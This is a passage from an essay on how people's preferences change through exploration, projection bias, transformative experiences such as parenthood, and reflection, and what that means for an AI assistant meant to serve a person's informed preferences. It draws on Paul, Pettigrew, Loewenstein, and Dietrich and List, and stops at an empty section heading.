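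Chan and colleagues model how a person discovers existing preferences. The average reward of each arm is fixed before the first round, and only the person's knowledge of it changes. Chan and colleagues nevertheless introduce the model by saying that preferences change with experience.

The robot's schedule causes a problem if Mara's enjoyment of a dish grows with practice. Suppose a dish is worth 4 to a beginner and 9 to someone who cooks it every week, and the skill fades without practice. Because the trials become rarer, Mara would be a beginner each time she tried the dish and would keep rating it at 4. A designer could fix this by adding her skill to the model as a variable that changes over time, and Chan and colleagues propose extensions of roughly this sort. The designer could still measure regret against a fixed set of wants.

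The difficulty is greater if trying things changes what Mara values. Suppose that ten weeks of Indian food would lead her to value Indian meals at 9 and Japanese meals at 5, and that ten weeks of Japanese food would do the reverse. A designer could model this as another changing state, but μ* would have no single value until the assistant had chosen a cuisine, and either choice would seem good by her later tastes. Informed preferences have the same problem as a target. They make sense if Mara already has a taste to learn about, but much less sense if the assistant's choice of dinners produced that taste.

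### Predicting future tastes

It would be simpler if Mara could say in advance what she would come to like. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), argue that people usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They call this projection bias, and in its simplest form they write it as

predicted utility = (1 − α) · u(*c*, *s*) + α · u(*c*, *s*′).

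Here *c* is what the person will consume, *s* is the state they will be in at the time, and *s*′ is the state they are in now. If α is 0, they predict their future tastes correctly. If α is 1, they assume their future tastes will match their present ones.

Suppose a vegetarian meal is worth 6 to Mara now and would be worth 9 after a year of practice, while meat stays at 8. With α at 0.5, she predicts that a vegetarian meal will be worth 0.5 · 9 + 0.5 · 6 = 7.5 next year. She expects to enjoy it more than she does now, but still less than meat, so she doesn't switch. If α were below one third, she would predict a value above 8 and might try eating vegetarian meals for a year.

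Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, ran an experiment that fits this pattern. They offered 200 people at workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered a week later, with a choice between fruit and less healthy food such as chocolate bars and crisps. Half the people chose just after lunch, when most would be full, and half chose in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry. Half of each group would receive the snack after lunch and the other half in the late afternoon, making four groups of 50. The table gives the share of each of the four groups that chose an unhealthy snack.

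| State when choosing | Snack due when hungry | Snack due when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

(The counts elsewhere in the paper imply 44% rather than 42%.) Both future and present hunger influenced people's choices. We can make a rough estimate of α by assuming that the groups whose state would be the same in a week show what people wanted in that state. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full were (42 − 26) / (78 − 26), or about 31%, of the way from what they would want then to what they wanted now. For full people choosing for a hungry afternoon, the figure is (78 − 56) / (78 − 26), or about 42%. These estimates are only an illustration because they use shares of people, not utilities.

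When Read and van Leeuwen returned with the snacks, they let people choose again. About 70 of the 99 who had chosen fruit now took an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. People whose hunger was the same on both occasions switched too, so projection bias doesn't explain this. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people give extra weight to immediate pleasure, and demand more self-control of their future selves than they exercise now. So an assistant can't assume that the later choice is better informed.

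Hunger is a passing state, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about lasting changes in taste. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that if people misjudge something as familiar as hunger, they are unlikely to do better with changes they have never experienced. They also cite evidence on longer adjustments. Non-patients predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Patients might use the scale differently than non-patients, but in one study a more precise scale widened the gap.

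The size of the bias varies a great deal. Loewenstein and Adler asked some students to name a selling price for a mug they had a 50% chance of winning. These students named $4.16, close to the $4.05 at which students without a mug valued it, while actual owners wanted $5.96. The students who might win a mug therefore failed to anticipate 94% of the effect of ownership, or 84% on a more cautious estimate.

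### The end-of-history illusion

People may also underestimate how much their tastes will change. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported six studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants described how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. People consistently predicted less change in their personalities, values and preferences, such as their favourite food or music, than people a decade older remembered. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion.

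Critics point out that the studies compared different people at one time instead of following the same people for ten years. If 40-year-olds exaggerate how much they have changed, or belong to a generation that changed more, 30-year-olds could seem to underestimate how much they will change when they do not. The researchers asked about favourite foods and music partly to address the possible exaggeration, since people should remember these better than their past personalities.

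Another criticism is that someone who expects to become either more or less outgoing, but can't tell which, may do best to predict no change. Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. Suppose ten people each see a 40% chance that their favourite food will change. Each should answer "no" when asked whether it will. If four people's favourites then change, all ten judged their chances correctly, but the group will seem to have expected no change. The illusion is therefore less secure than the finding about mugs, for which Loewenstein and Adler also compared the same people's predictions with their later prices.

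### Choosing what someone tries

What Mara says about food she has never eaten is weak evidence of what she would like after eating it. An assistant might try to correct for projection bias by solving the formula for her future utility:

u(*c*, *s*) = (predicted utility − α · present utility) / (1 − α).

If she predicts 7.5 and her present figure is 6, an α of 0.5 gives the right answer of 9, but an α of 0.3 gives about 8.1 and an α of 0.8 gives 13.5. Since estimates of α differ so much between mugs and snacks, correcting her prediction this way is a poor substitute for letting her try the food. The assistant could also tell her what people who made the same change say about it, though their tastes may have changed in ways that hers would not.

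Exploration is therefore valuable, and an assistant that offers only what Mara has already asked for will keep her from discovering other things she would enjoy. In the bandit model, the robot explores by overriding some of her requests, but an assistant that can talk to her can suggest that she try tofu instead.

The assistant's suggestions are harder to defend if trying things forms tastes. If it offers Indian food for ten weeks because the ingredients are cheap, Mara's later enthusiasm doesn't show that it had found the cuisine that suited her. The same worry applies to recommender systems, which select what people watch and read. It seems better to offer her a range of unfamiliar things, explain why each is on the list and let her choose before she has acquired a taste for any of them. Even a varied list influences her, but if the assistant suggests nothing, what she tries will still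 be influenced by what her local shop stocks.

The usual safeguard is to make trials reversible. Mara can eat vegetarian food for a month and go back to meat if she dislikes it, so she loses little if she predicted wrongly. For purchases that are hard to undo, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) similarly propose compulsory cooling-off periods in the working-paper version of *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*. A buyer excited by a car dealer would then have time to calm down before the sale is final.

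However, being able to reverse a choice can make people less satisfied with it. Gilbert and Ebert studied photography students choosing which of their prints to keep. Students who could change their minds later liked their prints less than those who could not. The students had not expected this to make any difference, and most participants wanted the option. Gilbert and Ebert conclude that being able to revise a choice interferes with the mental processes that normally make people satisfied with their choices.

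If the same applies to diets, vegetarian food would seem less enjoyable to Mara during a month when she could go back to meat at any dinner than after a firm commitment. On the discovery account, the trial would lead her to underestimate a taste she really has. But part of her liking might come from the commitment itself. The trial and the commitment would then produce different tastes, and it is hard to say which is the accurate measurement. Her satisfaction after committing might also resemble how she stopped wanting meat when her shop no longer sold it.

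This is a poor reason to stop people from changing their minds. Being stuck in the wrong career is far worse than being stuck with the wrong print, and greater satisfaction with a bad choice doesn't make it a good one. As a compromise, Mara could agree to a month without meat, stop reconsidering it every evening, and decide at the end whether to continue. That might give the new food a fairer trial, although Gilbert and Ebert's result doesn't show whether postponing the decision is enough to restore the lost satisfaction.

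## Transformative experience

Mara can give up meat for a month and go back if she dislikes it, but she can't try having a child that way. By the time she knew what being a parent was like, she would probably care about different things. L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, calls experiences of this kind transformative. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, she argues that people cannot rationally make such choices the way they usually try to, by imagining what each life would be like and picking the one they prefer. An assistant that tries to act on Mara's informed preferences has the same problem, because nobody can give her the missing information beforehand.

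### Durian and parenthood

An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without having it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses Paul's example of the durian fruit. Someone who has never eaten durian may hear that it smells like dead rats, or that people either love or despise it, but they won't know what it tastes like or how much they value the taste until they try it. Paul's *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019) adds that a new experience lets people accurately imagine other situations that involve it. Eating durian is unlikely to change what someone cares about, though, and anyone who dislikes it can stop eating it.

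An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences or how they define the kind of person they are. People who have a first child learn what it is like to be attached to their own child, and may come to care about the baby more than about themselves. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that both teach a person what something is like and change them personally, and she thinks the new knowledge leads to the new preferences. Going to war, emigrating and religious conversion can also qualify. The person stays the same in the legal sense. For example, Paul and Healy note in *Transformative Treatments* that having a child doesn't mean you need a new driving licence.

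### The argument

Paul's argument has five premises:

1. To choose rationally, a person works out how much they would value each possible outcome and picks the option with the highest expected utility.
2. In many personal choices, the value of an outcome depends partly on what it would be like to live it. Paul calls this part its subjective value.
3. If an outcome is epistemically transformative, a person cannot know what it would be like before they live it.
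4. Testimony from other people does not supply this knowledge.
5. The experience also changes the preferences by which the person will judge the outcome.

Mara has no number to enter in Savage's formula for the utility of having a child. Even if she had one, she would need to decide whether it should come from her current utility function or the one she would have as a parent.

Some decision theorists reject the first premise. In his survey of the debate, *Transformative Experience*, Villiger (2024) explains that the problem mostly disappears for anyone who thinks utilities only summarise a person's preferences. On that view, Mara has no value to look up, and her decision is rational as long as her preferences are consistent. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew agrees that Paul's challenge does not affect this view, but he points out that it leaves people with nothing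 to say when asked to justify a preference. The view also doesn't help someone who is undecided. If Mara asks her assistant whether she should have a child, she wants help forming a preference, so the assistant can't just consult an existing one.

### Spreading probability over possible values

Pettigrew's own objection is that Mara can treat her future utilities as one more thing she is uncertain about. She lists the utility functions she might turn out to have, gives each a probability, and calculates

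EU(child) = Σ P(my utility function is *u*<sub>*i*</sub>) · *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(child).

She can do this without knowing what parenthood is like, because the possible values are just numbers and she can gather evidence about which is likely. In Pettigrew's example, 70% of people surveyed from the same population assign a high utility to being a parent and 30% a low one. If "high" means 9, "low" means 1, and Mara's present life is worth 6 to her, then having a child scores 0.7 · 9 + 0.3 · 1 = 6.6, and she should have one. If only 60% assigned it a high utility, the score would be 5.8 and she should not.

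Paul replies that choosing in this way is inauthentic, because people should assess their preferences from their own point of view, and here all the evidence comes from others. She compares it to obeying a morality whose values one doesn't share. Pettigrew answers that he consults the survey to find out about himself. He would stop relying on the respondents' answers if he learned that their values were completely different from his in every other part of life, whereas someone merely deferring to the majority would not.

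Pettigrew seems right about this. People use statistics about others to decide whether to exercise, and nobody thinks that makes the decision less their own. Sebo and Paul (2019) argue that people cannot predict the value of a transformative outcome from good evidence when their own experience is a relevant part of it. That seems too strong if nearly everyone who resembled Mara reported the same thing.

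However, it can be hard to know which people resemble her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a problem raised by the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose 50% of people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who plans to decline one should not use the 50% figure to estimate her own chance. And anyone who can't rule out belonging to some other group that responds differently doesn't know that her chance is 50%.

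### Testimony about a mystery box

A related objection is that people can learn how good an experience is without learning what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a positive experience, but nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look.

Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, accepts that expert advice can fill the gap in one sense, since it gives people information about values that they can't get for themselves. But she thinks people also need to know what the experience is like, which advice leaves out. Someone could tell a man blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour if an operation gives him sight, and he still wouldn't know what seeing green is like. After the operation, he would probably get around less well than he does now, because he has spent his life developing skills that don't depend on sight, and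 his relationships would change. Knowing what sight is like would help him understand why those drawbacks were worth accepting.

The mystery box avoids this difficulty because nobody has to give up anything to look inside. But Paul's reply shows only that a choice based on testimony lacks something people want, not that the choice is irrational. If the man had good evidence that people like him were glad of the operation despite its costs, he could reasonably have it without being able to imagine the result. Whether he should trust their gladness is a separate problem, which arises because their preferences changed.

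### Imagining it from similar experiences

Other critics deny that parenthood is so hard to imagine. Elizabeth Harman suggests that people learn something about it by looking after a much younger sibling. Amy Kind thinks that someone with a good imagination could start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that new parents usually lose sleep and money, and many people already know what that is like.

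Paul replies to Harman that a person who knows enough about parenthood from caring for a sibling would not find it transformative, because the transformation happened earlier. This reply makes her argument harder to refute but narrows it to people who lack similar enough experiences. The argument is most convincing when applied to someone who gains or loses a sense. An assistant couldn't rely on a list of transformative events, and would have to ask whether Mara had helped to bring up a brother.

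Villiger reports that a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli found people no worse at predicting their feelings about transformative outcomes than about familiar ones. People may imagine parenthood fairly well, or they may predict familiar things badly too, like the students who misjudged how they would feel about owning a mug. Either way, the finding weakens Paul's claim that transformative choices pose a special problem of prediction. But Paul thinks people also need to know what their happiness will be about, and they may not know this even if they correctly predict how happy they will be.

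The John Templeton Foundation describes a study in which Paul and a colleague survey expectant parents before and after their child is born. They want to know whether new parents feel they have learned something profound that they could not have learned otherwise, however well they prepared. The answers could show how common this feeling is, but parents could have it without having learned much.

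### Reasons that don't depend on what it is like

The second premise also has critics, who argue that people can make these decisions without considering subjective value. Antti Kauppinen thinks people should choose something objectively valuable that builds on their past efforts and fits their commitments. Rachel McKinnon uses the example of gender transition. Many trans people suffer severe depression before transitioning and are at risk of suicide, so not transitioning can be bad enough that transitioning is rational even for someone who doesn't know what it will be like. Krister Bykvist accuses Paul of "texture fetishism", meaning an excessive concern with how experiences feel.

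Paul agrees that objective moral values matter. Pettigrew notes that, on Paul's view, a person can also rationally choose parenthood because they strongly want an heir. Paul's argument concerns choices that such reasons don't settle. A woman deciding between motherhood and a career without family constraints may find both worthwhile, and naturally wants to know what each life would be like before she gives one up. Villiger defends Paul by arguing that an unknown subjective value could always be large enough to outweigh the values a person can assess.

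If this were always true, a person could never rationally rely on any other reason, including the wish for an heir, because some unknown feeling might outweigh it. That conclusion is too strong. How much subjective value matters seems to depend on the person and the decision. Mara can assess her reason now if she wants a child mainly to raise a family with her partner, but Paul's problem applies if she is wondering whether she would enjoy being a parent.

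### Approval that comes from the change

The fifth premise creates a problem that better prediction would not solve. Pettigrew describes someone who now values time with friends more than time with family, but would value time with family more after adopting a child. Suppose Mara is like this and we know all her present and future utilities.

| | Life without a child | Life with a child |
|---|---|---|
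| By her present preferences | 8 | 5 |
| By the preferences she would have as a parent | 4 | 9 |

She will be glad of her decision whether or not she has a child, and if she doesn't, she will keep her present preferences. The 9 is higher than the 8, but this means little unless both rows use the same scale, which is hard to establish.

Some philosophers think that standard decision theory already has an answer. Yoaav Isaacs argues that people should use their current preferences, so the only difficulty with transformative choices is that they involve a lot of uncertainty. By this rule Mara should remain childless. Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, also finds no problem for standard theories when an event that follows the choice transforms the person. Paul replies that the usual advice to choose what you care about most becomes ambiguous, because Mara could apply it to what she cares about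 now or to what she would care about as a parent. Pettigrew proposes giving weight to both.

Paul does not think later approval settles the matter either. People who have had a frontal lobotomy seem happy and content, she writes, but this is no reason to have one. She makes the same point with an invented case in which all vampires say they love being vampires. Their testimony may show that a person would be happy after being bitten, but the bite itself produces that happiness. If an experience makes people approve of it, their approval is not independent evidence that it was right for them.

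A defender of parenthood could object that a lobotomy damages a person's judgment, whereas parents can still think clearly about what they gained and lost. This is a good reason to take parents more seriously than lobotomy patients. But someone can reason clearly from new preferences, and Mara, who doesn't have those preferences yet, may still wonder why they should guide her.

### Choosing in order to find out

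Paul proposes that people facing a transformative choice should instead ask whether they want to discover what the new experience is like and who they would become, regardless of how much they would enjoy it. Mara can rationally have a child if she wants to discover this about being a parent, or decline if she would rather keep her present life and remain the person she is. Paul thinks this explains why people who don't want children need not be making a mistake, even if statistics suggest that they would be happier as parents.

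Villiger describes three difficulties that critics have raised. If the value of discovery depends on what discovering is like, Mara can't know it beforehand. If it doesn't, an unknown subjective value could outweigh it, as it could the other reasons, and Paul hasn't explained why discovery should be an exception. The proposal also gives little guidance when both options are transformative. If Mara is choosing between having a child and moving permanently to another country, she would discover something new either way.

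Many people would also find curiosity a poor reason to have a child, because it ignores the child's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Paul could reply that choosing from self-interest ignores them too. That is a fair response to someone who recommends self-interest, but it doesn't show that curiosity is a good enough reason to have a child.

Wanting to find out therefore seems to be one good reason among several. Its practical advantage is that an assistant can ask about it now. Mara can already say whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like, even though she can't yet say how much she will value it.

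### Informed preferences that don't exist yet

In the health study example, an assistant only had to correct Mara's belief about the risk. To inform her preference about parenthood, it would have to imagine a Mara who knew what being a parent was like but kept her present values. If part of what parents learn is what it is like to love a child more than their own career, it is doubtful that anyone could know this and keep their old priorities, so learning it would change the preference the assistant was trying to inform.

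The assistant can still inform part of her preference by telling her how much sleep parents lose, what childcare costs and how having a child tends to affect women's earnings. She can judge these facts by the values she has now. But however much it tells her, there may be no single answer to what she would want if fully informed.

Having people rate advice after they see the outcome doesn't solve this. It works for televisions in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop because buyers who wanted a high resolution still want one when they get home. But if Mara rated her assistant's advice five years after having a child, she would be using preferences that the advice had helped to produce. Developers who trained an assistant on such ratings would reward it for leading people into any experience that made them approve of having had it.

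Paul and Healy show why more data may not reveal whether an experience has replaced a person's preferences. They imagine psychologists randomly assigning some students to take an introductory economics course. By the end, many of these students are more selfish and say they would never go back to their old way of thinking. The course may have helped them act on preferences they had all along, or it may have replaced their preferences. Both explanations predict the same difference between the two groups. Testing the students' selfishness beforehand would make the measurement more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right. Asking the students wouldn't either, because people whose preferences had been replaced might sincerely say that the course had shown them what they always wanted.

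Researchers also can't vary the order in which people experience parenthood and childlessness, as they could with cuisines, because someone who has been a parent for ten years can't go back to never having been one.

### Data on many people, or a friend

Suppose the assistant has records of 100,000 people who resembled Mara in age, income, work and what they said they wanted, including how they felt ten years after deciding whether to have a child. Mara's friend, who has two children, can describe only one person's experience. The assistant should be much better than the friend at predicting what will happen to Mara. It can look for groups that respond differently, as in Moss's example, and it can report on people who regretted their decision, whom Mara might never meet. The friend may also want Mara to have a child so that they can be parents together.

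But if 85% of parents and 85% of people without children are glad of their choice, Mara can't use the records to decide between the two. She would learn more if 40% of the parents wished they had not had children, because the outcome would then be bad for many people even by the preferences they formed as parents. This would still not be conclusive, since illness or exhaustion can also cause regret.

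Paul says that people should consider any information they can get from science and from their friends, but she objects to basing the decision on that information alone. Mara can't learn from the figures what being a parent would be like for her, and parenthood has already changed the parents who approve of it. She is also the one who would have to raise the child and become the person the choice creates. So the assistant can reasonably say that people like her are usually glad they had children, but shouldn't conclude that she ought to have one.

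The same objections apply to the friend, whom parenthood has also changed. But the friend can let Mara look after the children for a weekend. If Harman is right, the weekend would teach Mara something about being a parent that she could not learn from 100,000 records.

It may also matter whether Mara asked for advice. In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) argues that people have a moral right to discover for themselves who they will become, and that others may interfere with a transformative choice only if something outweighs this right. He counts rational persuasion as interference. According to Christ's College, Cambridge, he allows some advice that people ask for, such as factual information. In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver (2026) argues that people have a right to refuse transformative experiences because they are entitled to affirm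 the life they have made for themselves.

In *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025) reject Akhlaghi's new right. They argue that it can't hold for many transformative choices and would cover many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. But they agree that trying to influence these choices, even by rational argument, is justified less often than people assume. An assistant could therefore answer Mara's questions about parenthood fully and still have good reason not to start trying to persuade her either way.

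This caution is especially important for less obvious kinds of influence. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges, which steer people towards an option without removing the others, when they make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew objects that this test fails for transformative choices if the later self does the judging. An assistant could nudge Mara towards having a child or away from it, and given the preferences in the table, she would be glad of the result either way.

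## Reflection on one's own values

In one of Mara's six histories, she thought about how she treats her dog, then about pigs, and concluded that her concern for animals was inconsistent. She had not read a new study or tried a new food. Reflection also differs from having a child, because she could do all the thinking before she changed anything about her life. This kind of change may therefore seem easy for an AI system to anticipate. If an assistant knows what Mara believes and values, perhaps it can work out what she would prefer after further thought, and serve those preferences. Whether it should do this depends on what reflection involves and whether it could lead her to more than one conclusion.

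### What people do when they reflect

Some reflection removes inconsistencies. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a person who starts from the moral judgments she is most confident of when she is calm, and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she can revise either one, and she keeps revising until they fit. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium. For example, Mara might accept that nobody should make animals suffer for pleasure, but see nothing wrong with eating bacon from a factory farm, even though she knows how the pigs live. To reach equilibrium, she has to revise the principle or the judgment, but the method doesn't specify which.

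Ordinary preferences can come under the same pressure. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine Logan, who prefers Melville to Shakespeare and Shakespeare to Goethe. When he notices this, he may come to prefer Melville to Goethe as well, just to keep his ranking consistent.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed testing desires by repeatedly bringing the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, and seeing which desires survive. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and counted a desire as rational if it would survive. Suppose Mara dislikes lentils because of a terrible stew she ate at school. If the dislike faded once she kept reminding herself that most lentil dishes taste nothing like it, it was irrational in Brandt's sense. His test also covers facts that people have yet to learn, so it overlaps with the correction of false beliefs. But Mara already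 knew that the stew was unusual, and this knowledge had never affected her appetite.

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants some other desire to determine what he does. Frankfurt called this second want a second-order volition. He contrasted the addict with a "wanton", who follows whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one it is. If Mara wishes that her appetite for bacon didn't determine what she eats, she is like the addict, on a smaller scale.

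These activities can give conflicting results. Mara's appetite for bacon might survive repeated vivid reminders about farms, so Brandt would call it rational, even though she still wished it didn't move her. Or she might be comfortable with her appetite until she noticed that it conflicted with one of her principles. So an assistant can't aim at her "reflective preferences" without specifying the kind of reflection.

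### How a new consideration changes a preference

None of these accounts explains how thinking about a dog could change what someone wants for dinner. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, offer a model that does. They suggest that people form preferences by looking at some of an option's properties and ignoring the rest. They call the set of properties that currently motivate a person her motivational state, *M*. For any two options *x* and *y*,

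*x* ≽<sub>*M*</sub> *y* if and only if {P in *M* : *x* has P} ≥ {P in *M* : *y* has P}.

The left side means that she likes *x* at least as much as *y* when she is in state *M*. On the right, ≥ is her "weighing relation", which ranks combinations of properties. The weighing relation stays the same over time, and her preferences change when properties enter or leave *M*.

Suppose beef chilli has a rich flavour, and bean chilli is cheap and harms no animals. Mara ranks "cheap and harmless" above "rich flavour", but she ranks "rich flavour" above "cheap" alone or "harmless" alone.

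| What motivates Mara | What counts for beef | What counts for beans | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flavour and price | Rich flavour | Cheap | Beef |
| Flavour, price and harm to animals | Rich flavour | Cheap and harmless | Beans |
| Flavour and harm to animals | Rich flavour | Harmless | Beef |

Thinking about pigs takes her from the first row to the second. The third row shows what might happen after a pay rise. If price stopped motivating her, she would go back to beef, even though she cared about animals as much as before.

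Dietrich and List prove that, given a technical assumption about which motivational states are possible, preferences fit this pattern exactly when they meet two conditions. First, the person is indifferent between options that share all the properties that motivate her. Second, when a new property starts to motivate her, her preference between any two options that lack it stays the same.

Dietrich and List also doubt that an economist could redescribe Mara's change as learning. She would have needed to assign some probability beforehand to everything she later took into account, but people are sometimes unaware of a consideration. Their earlier paper, *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2009), likewise distinguishes learning information from changes that come from experience or psychological shifts.

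Dietrich and List argue that the model makes testable predictions once someone adds an assumption about what can motivate people. For example, if at most three properties can motivate Mara at once, she can sort her options into at most 2³ = 8 levels of preference. Without such an assumption, the model may seem able to explain anything, since one can always suppose that some property began to matter.

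It is still hard to tell which properties motivate Mara. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, where the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue. A model in which only the colour of the cup mattered would predict the same choice. If beef came in red packets and beans in green, an assistant with only Mara's receipts would have the same trouble and would have to ask her. Schwarz suggests defining the relevant properties as the person's reasons for her preference, but then the model can't also explain what a reason is.

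The model also treats reflection just like advertising. Harm to animals might enter Mara's motivational state because she compared her dog with a pig, or because she walked past a poster. It might drop out again because a supermarket put a picture of a smiling pig on the packet. Judging one of these changes to be better than another requires a view about which properties she ought to consider, or how she ought to weigh them. Dietrich and List show where such standards would fit into the model but leave open what the standards should be.

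### Why trust reflection?

Most people think that a preference someone has thought through deserves more weight than one she hasn't. One can set out the argument for this as follows:

1. Unreflective preferences often involve inconsistencies, neglect facts the person already knows, or come from desires she would rather not act on.
2. These are faults by her own standards.
3. Reflection tends to remove such faults without adding as many new ones.
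4. A preference with fewer faults by her own standards is a better guide to what she wants.
5. Therefore, anyone acting on her behalf should give more weight to what she prefers after reflection.

The second premise explains much of the argument's appeal, because it relies on standards Mara already has and nobody has to tell her what is worth caring about. But some people don't mind being inconsistent. If Mara loved her dog, ate pork and felt no need to reconcile the two, it would be odd to call this a fault by *her* standards. One could reply that she would mind if she thought about it more, but this assumes she should judge herself by her reflective standards, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

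The third premise is a psychological claim, and it is often false. Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists argue that people frequently reason to justify conclusions they have already reached. Mara could spend an evening thinking about pigs and end up with a better excuse for eating them. Reflection can also go badly when someone who is depressed or frightened dwells on one side of a question.

Even with these exceptions, the argument seems right about clear cases. If Mara forgot that her favourite restaurant closes on Mondays and also forgot her resolution to save money, almost anyone would favour the choice she would have made if she had remembered both. It is harder to decide when two people, or the same person on two different evenings, reflect equally well and disagree.

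### Order and starting point

Suppose Mara is inclined to believe three things:

- It is wrong to kill a dog for food.
- It is fine to kill a pig for food.
- There is no morally relevant difference between dogs and pigs.

Any two of these claims are consistent, but all three together are not. Suppose she considers them one at a time and accepts each unless it contradicts what she has already accepted. She will accept the first two and reject the last. If the claim about pigs comes last, she gives up pork. If the claim about dogs comes last, she decides that she has been sentimental about them. If the comparison comes last, she concludes that there must be some difference after all. If the order were random, each of these outcomes would have a one-in-three chance, and each would leave her with consistent views.

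A more careful thinker would go back and give up whichever claim she was least sure of. If Mara were 95% confident about dogs, 80% confident about the comparison and 60% confident about pigs, she would give up the claim about pigs, regardless of the order in which she considered the three. This reply works as long as her confidence is stable. But her confidence may depend on whether she has just been playing with her dog or eating with her grandparents, and people asked on different days who should receive a donated kidney don't always give the same answer.

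Her starting point also matters. Someone who grew up on a pig farm might begin with 95% confidence that eating pigs is fine and 60% confidence that eating dogs is wrong. She would use the same method and give up the claim about dogs. Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium, in which people also consider rival theories and the arguments for them, hope it would bring the two women closer together. It may, but each would judge the new arguments partly by the convictions she started with.

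### Could anyone be fully informed?

Some philosophers try to avoid these problems by appealing to what a person would want with full information. They suggest that if Mara considered everything, it wouldn't matter what she considered first. David Velleman, Connie Rosati and David Sobel have each raised difficulties for this idea.

Velleman criticized Brandt's test in a 1988 paper. He pointed out that people can represent the same facts vividly in different ways, which may affect their desires differently. Mara could learn about a slaughterhouse from a film, a novel or a worker's description of an ordinary shift. All three could be accurate and still horrify her to different degrees. So "vivid information" doesn't define a single test unless someone specifies how to present it.

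Sobel argued in 1994 that full information about possible lives may be impossible. To compare lives fairly, an adviser would have to know what living each one is like. But living contentedly in a remote village may feel the way it does partly because one has never known anything else. If the adviser lived one life after another, memories of the earlier lives would alter the later ones. If she forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, she would have to take in an enormous number of incompatible points of view at once, and it isn't clear that anyone could do that and still compare the lives sensibly.

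Rosati (1995) asked why Mara should care what such an adviser wants. Someone who had absorbed all this information might have a very different personality, and Mara could reasonably regard her as a stranger. Peter Railton had already suggested that the adviser should consider what she would want her ordinary, uninformed self to want, instead of what she would want for herself. This prevents a fully informed Mara who likes obscure poetry from prescribing it to the real Mara, who would hate it. But it doesn't answer Rosati's objection, because the adviser would still use her own values to decide what is good for Mara.

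These objections are much stronger against *full* information than against *more* information. Mara can benefit from remembering that the school stew was unusual without knowing every possible life. But an assistant can't treat "what she would want if she knew everything" as a fixed target that it gets closer to with each added fact.

### Choosing how to reflect

Any account of ideal reflection also has to specify the conditions for reflection, which requires value judgments. One version of Mara might spend a month thinking about meat in a philosophy seminar, while another spends the month working on a pig farm. In the seminar she would give more weight to consistency, and on the farm she would give more to feelings about particular animals and to the livelihoods of the people who keep them. If the two versions reach different conclusions, someone who calls the seminar the better procedure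 has already taken a position on how much these things matter, which is part of what Mara was trying to decide.

In science, we can prefer one method of inquiry to another because it gives more accurate results. But if reflection *determines* what is valuable for Mara, there is no independent answer to check a method of reflection against.

Mara could choose for herself how to reflect. If she trusts calm discussion more than strong emotion, it seems respectful to go along with that. But she may have no settled view, or several conflicting ones. And if her present view about how to reflect always decides the matter, she can never find out that it was a mistake. For example, someone brought up to distrust all outside influences might choose a procedure that would never expose her to a good objection.

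One could instead ask which procedure she would choose after reflecting well, but answering that requires already knowing what reflecting well involves. Her approval of a procedure after going through it isn't enough either, because a cult's programme, or the vampire's bite in Paul's example, can also leave people glad of what happened to them.

Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, defends idealisation. He argues that it is central to subjectivism, the view that what is good for a person depends on her own attitudes, although he thinks most subjectivists have idealised in the wrong way. If he is right, one can't escape the problem by using whatever Mara wants at the moment, because that is also a choice about which of her attitudes to count, and an unattractive one when she is tired or confused.

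A second reply is that different procedures may lead to the same conclusions on many questions. Perhaps Mara would reject the cruellest farming methods after either the seminar or the farm, and her conclusions would differ only on whether to eat pigs that have lived well. An assistant could then be fairly confident that she would prefer pork from better-treated pigs to the cheapest pork, without knowing whether she would become a vegetarian. This reply seems right, but it helps least with the questions on which the procedures lead to different conclusions, which are the ones Mara would most want guidance on.

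A third reply denies that her reflective self has final authority. Mara can treat the conclusions she would reach in the seminar and on the farm as advice, and decide how far to follow each. On this view, if her values don't yet settle the question about pigs, reflection is partly how she makes up her mind, and there may be no answer until she does. Strohmaier and Messerli mention a related gap in Dietrich and List's model, which doesn't cover people who gain a preference between options they had never ranked. Even if an assistant accurately predicted Mara's conclusion in such a case, she would still have to make the decision herself.

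### Does reflection change what people do?

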